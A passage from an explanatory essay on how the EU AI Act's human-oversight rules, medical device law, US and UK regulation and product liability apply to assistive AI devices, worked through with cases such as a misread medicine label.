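It is also unclear how far a device may overrule its overseer, as a wheelchair does when it refuses to drive into a wall. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) discusses aircraft whose flight software can override the pilot to prevent human error. Laux thought the draft Act could allow such overrides for some steps in a chain of decisions, especially if legislators adopted a European Parliament amendment against human interference that increases risk.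 The final article does not include that exception, but a maker could still point out that overseers need their oversight powers only "as appropriate and proportionate."

Article 14 requires a second person only for certain biometric systems, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to a recital of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The word "separately" fits the evidence that a second check is worth more when the checker doesn't know the first person's verdict, but the article does not explicitly require this.

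The two-person rule does not apply to assistive devices in general, so Article 14 does not require a second person to check a medicine label, a fall alarm or an AI-written sentence. Glasses that name passers-by for a blind wearer might count as biometric identification, but the rule applies only to deployers, which would not include someone who wears the glasses privately.

### Which assistive devices are high-risk?

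An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety law, for which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of one, under one of the EU laws that the Act lists, such as the law on medical devices. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

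Shojaei and colleagues note that medical devices in the EU's classes IIa, IIb and III need an outside assessment. Makers normally certify class I devices themselves, with some exceptions, such as devices with a measuring function. A self-certified device fails the second condition and is therefore not high-risk by this route, however much AI it contains.

The Commission's draft treats lane assistance in a car as a safety component, even if the maker sells it as a convenience, because unexpected steering could cause a collision. The same reasoning would apply to the software that shares the steering with Rosa. But her chair would still not be high-risk, because powered wheelchairs are normally in class I, where the maker certifies the product itself and no outside body has to assess it. This is hard to justify from the rider's point of view, since a kerb is equally dangerous whoever certifies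 the chair.

Under the July 2026 amendments to the Act, AI intended solely for "user assistance" or convenience does not perform a safety function (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That phrase could mislead makers of assistive devices, because under the next paragraph AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy of the official text). The Commission's draft, which predates the amendments, counts wrong outputs as failures but excludes purely financial loss and inconvenience. On that reading, a wrong dose could count as such a failure, but an embarrassing sentence from an AAC device could not.

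An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is on a list. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* gives the listed areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Describing a room, captioning speech and suggesting words are not on the list, so a general consumer app does not become high-risk just because a blind person depends on it.

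Some monitoring devices may be on the high-risk list, though. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which would cover a camera that detects anger and alerts a carer. The list also covers software that sets priorities for emergency responders. A telecare centre that used AI to decide which callers get an ambulance first could come under the Act, even if its fall detectors did not.

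Label-reading apps are the hardest to classify. EU law defines medical devices to include products intended to compensate for a disability, and software that informs treatment decisions is usually in class IIa or higher. An app sold to help blind people take their medicines could therefore be a high-risk medical device. Its classification depends on the purpose the maker states in its instructions and advertising. A maker that tells users not to rely on the app for medicines may avoid these rules, even though many people use it for medicines.

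| Device | Likely position in EU law | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | Medical device, class III | Yes |
| Implanted brain-computer interface | Medical device, class III | Yes, if it uses AI as a safety component or is itself an AI product |
| Wheelchair with AI steering | Medical device, normally class I | Normally no |
| Robot arm sold as ordinary machinery | Machinery | Possibly, but Article 14 does not apply directly |
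| App intended to guide medicine use | Probably a medical device, class IIa or higher | Probably yes |
| General scene-description app | Consumer software | Normally no |
| Emotion-detecting camera for carers | On the Act's list of uses | Yes |

Robot arms are in this position because the July amendments moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. The amendments did not move medical devices, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where product law already gives equal or better protection.

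Devices outside the high-risk class must still comply with other laws. The maker of a class I wheelchair must manage its risks, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. Shojaei and colleagues found that medical device law also requires makers to report significant increases in non-serious incidents, which the AI Act does not require. But the requirement for human oversight comes almost entirely from the AI Act, so a wheelchair maker may have to report a significant increase in near misses without having to show that anyone can oversee the steering.

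### Later dates and a missing standard

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

The amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after these dates. An insulin system that went on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 14 as long as its maker didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

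The Act already requires makers of AI that generates speech or text to mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect. Makers of systems sold before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The Act makes exceptions for standard editing and for output that does not substantially change the user's input, but it is unclear whether these cover a synthetic voice that speaks an AAC user's own words. Staff at a bank once mistook a caller with such a voice for an AI. If the exceptions don't apply, the bank's software might detect the mark and reject the call.

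A standard on human oversight would turn the general wording of Article 14 into requirements that a maker can follow and an inspector can check. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European draft, prEN 18229-3, in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. DIN says it is meant for organisations that supply AI systems and is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify how to oversee a wheelchair. A parallel draft on record-keeping, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is a draft international guide on the same subject.

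Authorities presume that a product complies with the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, but none of these drafts yet gives makers that legal benefit. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management.

The content of the standard will matter as much as its date. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that an insulin pump has an alarm and a stop control, but it would take an experiment to show whether a deaf user wakes and presses the control in time.

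### The United States and Britain

The US has no general equivalent of Article 14. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat or mitigate a disease or to affect how the body works. Powered wheelchairs and powered exoskeletons are in the FDA's middle risk class, and their makers normally need FDA clearance before selling them. A maker that can certify its own wheelchair in Europe may therefore face an outside review in the US.

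The FDA also regulates communication aids for people with physical impairments, including reading machines, but exempts them from review before sale. The definition of these aids requires a medical purpose, so a general assistant on a phone does not become a medical device just because blind people find it useful. Similarly, under the FDA's software policy, a phone used as a magnifying glass is not a medical device unless its maker specifically intends it for medical purposes.

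In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on how makers should describe, test and monitor AI in medical devices throughout the devices' life. In August 2025, it updated its guidance on change plans, which let makers get future software updates authorised in advance. In January 2026, it relaxed its approach to some decision-support software and low-risk wellness products. But the statutory exemption for decision support covers only software for health professionals, so an app intended to tell a patient how many tablets to take cannot use it.

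Companies whose apps the FDA does not regulate must still advertise them honestly. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission required accessiBe, which sold an AI tool for making websites accessible, to pay $1 million over claims that the tool could make any website comply with accessibility guidelines. Such enforcement punishes exaggerated claims but does not require anyone to check an app's answers.

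Britain also relies mainly on medical device law. Makers certify class I devices themselves, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supervises the market. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required makers to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed in 2021 that developers of medical AI should focus on how the person and the AI perform together. Joint performance is the right thing to measure for a cascade, but this guiding principle is not legally binding.

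### Can a duty to oversee make matters worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. According to Laux, Green concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. They rely too much on some algorithmic advice and too little on other advice, and they judge its accuracy poorly.

Green also objects that a duty to oversee can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can buy unreliable software, assign an official to oversee it and tell critics that a human makes the final decision. The official then takes the blame for errors that the agency and the vendor could have prevented. Green proposes that agencies show that the software is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and submit this justification for public review before using the software.

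Two points in Laux's paper support Green. He cites a study in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. A "human verified" label on a medicine reading could therefore make a user less careful even if the human adds little. EU data protection law restricts decisions made solely by machines, and Laux also describes critics' concern that an organisation might avoid this rule by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. The EU's data protection authorities have said that a token gesture is not enough.

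One reply to Green is that Article 14 requires effective oversight, and approving outputs without reviewing them is not effective. This holds only if someone measures effectiveness, and the standard that might explain how to do so is unfinished. Another reply is that Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often cannot escape, whereas a blind person may freely choose an app with known flaws because the alternative is to ask a neighbour. That applies to Ana, but not to a care home resident whose managers chose the sensors.

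Laux accepts much of Green's evidence and tries to design around it. His starting point is that democracies earn trust by building in distrust, for example by holding elections and letting courts review decisions. He proposes doing the same to the people who oversee AI, since they may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. His "institutionalised distrust" has six principles, which a remote reading service could apply like this:

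| Laux's principle | What a reading service might do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Publish its reasons for using human checks, with evidence that they catch errors |
| Periodical mandates | Retest interpreters and renew their authority for a fixed time |
| Collective decisions | Have two people decide on the riskiest readings |
| Limited competence | Let interpreters read labels but not advise on doses |
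| Justiciability and accountability | Give users a way to challenge a reading and get a remedy |
| Transparency | Tell users who checked what, and publish miss rates |

Laux developed these principles mainly for public institutions, and some would be expensive for a small company or a volunteer service. Collective decisions are the least useful of the six here, because two people who see the same answer may make the same mistake. Justification best answers Green's criticism, since a service that had to publish its miss rate could not treat a human's presence as proof of safety. None of this should lead to distrust of the user, who did not choose the interpreters and cannot audit them.

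### One wrong reading, four parties

Suppose Ana gets another bottle of tablets. The dose on the label is one a day, but the app reads it as "4." She sends the answer to a separate company's checking service, where an interpreter glances at the photograph and the app's answer side by side and confirms the "4." Ana takes four tablets a day for three days and ends up in hospital.

The app's maker is the obvious first defendant. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and holds its maker liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if the maker was not careless. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker could not reduce what it owes Ana by blaming the interpreter, though it might recover part of the money from the service. It also could not exclude liability in its terms of use, but a warning not to use the app for medicines would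 matter, because a court considers both how a product is presented and how people can be expected to use it.

The checking service sold a human check, so Ana's claim against it would probably rest on contract or negligence. She could argue that the service should have hidden the app's answer from the interpreter. But she would also have to show that this would have prevented the harm. If interpreters catch a share *s* of errors when they see the app's answer and a share *h* when they don't, the chance that hiding it would have stopped an error that got through is

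$$\frac{h-s}{1-s},$$

assuming that hiding the answer never makes an interpreter miss an error they would otherwise have caught. With *h* = 80% and *s* = 40%, the chance is two in three. Ana could then say that the design more likely than not caused her injury, which is the usual test in English and American courts. With *s* = 70%, the chance falls to one in three, and she would probably lose on this point even though the design was worse than it should have been.

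The interpreter may be the least sensible person to sue, despite having made the last mistake. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and an interpreter who had ten seconds per picture was working to the employer's schedule. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that, when AI causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter. It also warns that oversight can't address every risk. If the interpreter had been an unpaid volunteer, there might be no employer to sue, and legal systems differ on how much care a stranger owes when helping for free.

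Ana's own conduct could reduce her compensation, for example if she ignored a clear and accessible warning. Her blindness alone should not count against her. The UN disability convention protects equal legal capacity, which includes responsibility for one's choices, but it would be unfair to blame her for missing an error that she paid someone else to look for.

The AI Act might matter little in this case. If the app is ordinary consumer software, Article 14 does not apply to it, and providing a poor check does not break the Act.

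### Where the law is unsettled

The new liability directive covers software, but its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The maker of Ana's app could argue that "take 4" is only information. Ana's better argument is that the software failed at its task, which was to report what was on the label. US courts face a similar question. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

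It is also unclear whether a human check can be part of the product. The directive treats some digital services as components of a product if the product needs them to perform its functions. If a maker builds an interpreter's approval into its app, a court would have to decide whether the interpreter's mistake is a defect in the product or a poor service. The maker would be liable for a defect even if it had not been careless, but for a poor service Ana would normally have to prove that the service was careless.

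The EU dropped a separate proposal on negligence claims involving AI in 2025, so national rules still govern many such claims. Shojaei and colleagues found related gaps in the guidance for hospitals, particularly on software updates, human oversight and what healthcare providers must do. People at home lack the lawyers and incident teams that hospitals have to work through these gaps.

### The records that decide a case

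Without records, each party can blame another. The maker can say the photograph was blurred, the service can say its interpreter never saw an error, and Ana may be unable to prove what either told her.

| Record | Question it can answer | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph and the bottle itself | Was the label readable, and what did it say? | Maker or service, and Ana |
| Software version, full answer and any warning | Did the app misread the label, and what did Ana hear? | Maker |
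| Earlier reports of the same error | Did the maker know about the problem? | Maker |
| What the interpreter saw, in what order and for how long | Was the check independent and unhurried? | Service |
| Results of tests with planted errors | How often do interpreters miss errors with each design? | Service |
| Interpreter's training and instructions | Did the interpreter or the employer fall short? | Service |
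| Prescription and hospital records | What was the right dose, and did the wrong one cause the harm? | Pharmacy and hospital |

Most of these records belong to the companies that Ana might sue. The new directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

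The AI Act will require makers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, but the directive gives an injured person three years to sue from when they learn of the harm, the defect and who is liable. A maker could follow the minimum and still delete the log long before a claim arrives, and a court can't order a company to produce records that no longer exist. If Ana's app is not high-risk, the Act does not require a log.

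Keeping everything for three years would put Ana's privacy at risk, because the records would reveal every medicine, letter and bank statement she photographed. A service could delete ordinary sessions after a few weeks but let users save the full record of any session with one command. It should also save the record automatically whenever a user reports harm. This would protect Ana if she discovered the error before the record was deleted, but not someone who took the wrong dose for months without suspecting that the assistant had misread the label. Sessions about medicines may therefore need to be kept longer, though users should be able to shorten that period.
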